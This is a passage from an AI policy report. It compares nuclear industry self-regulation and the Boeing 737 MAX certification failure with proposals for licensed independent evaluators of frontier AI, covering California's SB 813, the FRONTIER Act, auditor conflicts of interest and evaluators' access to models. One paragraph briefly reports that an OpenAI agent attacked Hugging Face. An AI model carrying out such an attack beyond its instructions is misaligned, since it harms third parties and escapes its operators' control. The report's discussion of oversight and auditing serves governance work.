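Even so, peer pressure sometimes worked only when the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also acted. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left.

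Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules in the same period, so INPO wasn't responsible for all of the decline. Both organizations missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

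### How delegation failed at Boeing

The aviation regulator, the FAA, has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work. From 2009, members of a Boeing unit approved designs on the FAA's behalf while still reporting to Boeing managers.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The plane had software called MCAS that could push its nose down without the pilot's command. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and let it act at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't know this, and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software also relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

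A House committee later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the responding employees who did this work for the FAA reported undue pressure. But the FAA also failed when it did have evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, and the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

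The FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the disaster. In 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The table compares the two cases with AI.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Boeing 737 MAX | AI in December 2026 |
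|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers work outside the company they judge | Yes | No | Sometimes, at the company's invitation |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Hardly, since Airbus could gain customers | Partly |
| Every company takes part | Yes | Yes, by law | No |
| A regulator can stop a dangerous product | Yes | Yes | Only with laws written for other purposes |
| The regulator learns what the reviewers know | Mostly | No | Only if the company agrees |
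| Reviewers know what safe practice looks like | Mostly | Mostly | For some dangers only |

The FAA could legally have kept the 737 MAX on the ground, but it didn't know enough about MCAS to see why it should. A law that let officials block AI models would therefore fix only part of the problem. Officials would also need evaluators who report to them directly and don't depend on the developer for their careers.

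Competition makes it harder for AI companies to copy INPO. When INPO began, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions, so an operator lost little by teaching another how to avoid an accident. An AI developer that explains its methods to a rival may lose customers to that rival. AI companies still have some of the same motive to watch each other, because a disaster would hurt the whole industry by provoking harsh laws. But the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would begin without Meta and without government oversight, whereas INPO included all the nuclear operators and the NRC regulated the industry.

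INPO could also draw on the experience of the navy, which already knew a good deal about running reactors safely. INPO's first president had commanded the first nuclear submarine. Nobody has comparable experience of keeping highly capable AI agents under control.

The White House accord with AI companies has some features of supervised self-regulation. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of Semafor's reporting, the six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. By the end of January 2027, they are to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent committees to review whether they keep their promises. They haven't fully defined the "key areas" that the controls will monitor, so an auditor hired in December may not know what to audit. The accord is also voluntary, so it lacks the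 legal backing that INPO had.

### Licensed evaluators in theory

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later cofounded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market that would divide oversight more formally among government, private regulators and AI companies. The government would decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits. Companies that build or use AI would buy the services of one of these regulators, which would supervise them directly. The government would check whether the regulators achieve the outcome.

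Suppose the government decides that a model must not make it much easier for a novice to produce a dangerous virus. One evaluator tests this by having volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. Another develops an automated test that is just as accurate and costs half as much. A developer can choose the cheaper evaluator, and officials don't have to invent either test. Clark and Hadfield would require every evaluator to achieve the public goal, so they don't want evaluators to compete on how well they achieve it.

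*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this idea and predicts that AI agents will let small teams do much more regulatory work. It also suggests that competition between private bodies could reveal better ways to govern AI, which a single agency using one method might never try.

The theory is harder to apply to rare disasters. A city can judge its garbage contractor by looking at the streets. But suppose careful evaluators keep the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, while lax ones let it rise to 1 in 100. The chance of going ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99 percent under the careful evaluators and about 90 percent under the lax ones. Officials would learn almost nothing from such a decade about which kind they had licensed. They would have to judge the evaluators' methods instead, which requires much of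 the expertise the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark themselves say in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that such markets won't work in all circumstances.

### The laws that have adopted the idea

Fathom calls its licensed evaluators independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Its 2025 proposal was voluntary. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies would seek certification in return for some protection from liability.

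CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft of the California bill would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. That was sensible, because a certificate from a careless evaluator could have defeated a valid lawsuit, but it also removed developers' main reason to volunteer for certification.

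Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs, but does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws.

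The software trade association BSA called a California system for IVOs "premature", though it welcomed late amendments that removed a planned state commission and a duty to develop minimum standards. Those amendments took out half of Clark and Hadfield's design, so California will approve evaluators without specifying how safe a model has to be.

Virginia ordered a study of IVOs in April 2026, and Connecticut's legislature later passed a voluntary pilot program, according to Fathom (2026). Illinois went further in July with the first state AI law to require large developers to hire independent auditors, according to the legal publication WSGR Data Advisor. The Illinois auditors assess whether a company complies with the law's requirements. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own safety policy, the company could pass the audit even if that policy is weak.

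The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require both kinds of check. An annual audit would check whether a large developer followed its safety framework. The largest developers would also need an IVO to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework was good enough, including for models they use only internally. The IVO would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its planned corrections, and the IVO another seven to say whether they were adequate.

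Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls the July bill the most promising proposal so far, because it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. A coalition of advocacy groups wants firmer rules. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), it asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. The two positions are compatible if Congress requires a level of safety and lets evaluators choose the tests.

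### Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a good report, but an IVO that wants the company's business next year still has a reason to assess it leniently.

The small number of clients makes this worse. The blog commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover about five companies. If three IVOs split these companies between them, each would have one or two clients, so offending one client could cost an IVO at least half its income from this work.

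Gifts can create a similar dependence. METR investigated an OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to an article reposted in the California State Senate's *In The News*. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR's findings could still be correct, but an investigator shouldn't need a donation from the company it is investigating.

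The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution control in India. Factories in the state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

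AI tests are less clear-cut than smoke measurements, so rechecking them would be harder. But Congress could easily copy the other two changes by charging developers a compulsory fee and letting a regulator assign the evaluators. Companies could no longer choose their evaluator, which would remove some of the competition that Clark and Hadfield want. The loss seems small, since there would be little competition with five clients anyway.

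The FRONTIER Act would still let companies choose their IVOs, but it tries to deter IVOs from being lenient. The Commerce Department would receive each report directly, so a company couldn't hide a bad one and look for a more lenient IVO. The department could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. It would have to revoke the license of an IVO that approved inadequately protected models, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. However, the bill's verification section doesn't require a company to explain why it changed IVOs. Publicly traded American companies have to give such an explanation when they change financial auditors after a disagreement.

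Officials might also hesitate to revoke a license. If one of three IVOs lost its license, the other two might not have the staff to take over its clients. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office that would make such decisions.

The July bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when willful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so lawsuits by victims couldn't provide the missing discipline. This protection is reasonable, because no small evaluator could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and few would accept the work if they might have to. But it means nearly all the pressure on IVOs would come from the department that licenses them.

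### Access to models and to secrets

Evaluators now see only what a developer agrees to show them. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk report without the underlying data. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and companies that refused would face fines. IVOs' reports would have to describe any important limits on their access. SB 813 contains no comparable right of access.

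Giving evaluators more access also creates more opportunities for theft, since an evaluator that holds a copy of a model is likely to have weaker defenses than the developer. Evaluators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises, and the bill would let companies set reasonable security rules.

Classified threats are harder to assess, because evaluators without clearances can't compare a model's hacking ability with that of foreign intelligence services. The FRONTIER Act's sections on licensing and verification don't provide for security clearances. The government could clear some of an evaluator's staff, as it does for defense contractors. But that would exclude many foreign experts, and an evaluator that needed its clearances to stay in business might hesitate to criticize the government.

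Splitting the tests between the evaluator and the NSA would avoid much of this. The evaluator could measure what the model can do, and the NSA could compare the results with what it knows about real attackers. Only the comparison would have to be secret, so outsiders could still criticize the evaluator's work.

### What evaluators could and couldn't take on

Private evaluators are well suited to testing models for hacking and biological dangers, trying to bypass their safeguards, and trying to break into the computers that hold them. They could also investigate when an AI agent acts outside its instructions. They can do all of this without intercepted messages or the power to arrest anyone.

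Independent evaluators can't trace an attack to a foreign government without help from the intelligence services, and they can't respond to the attack. They also can't stop a release on their own authority. Under the July bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. The referral would do little good if the secretary didn't act on it, as happened with the FAA's estimate of further crashes.

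The bill would also have IVOs decide how much danger a model's benefits justify, because it defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No test can settle that question, and IVOs shouldn't decide it alone. Congress or an accountable agency could set the limit on acceptable risk, and evaluators could test whether a model stays below it.

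Independent evaluators would have little oversight of military use. The July bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an IVO would have no duty to examine the Department of War's lawful use of a model. An evaluator could still test whether a model reliably refuses to choose targets without a human, but Congress and the courts would have to decide whether the department may ask a model to choose them.
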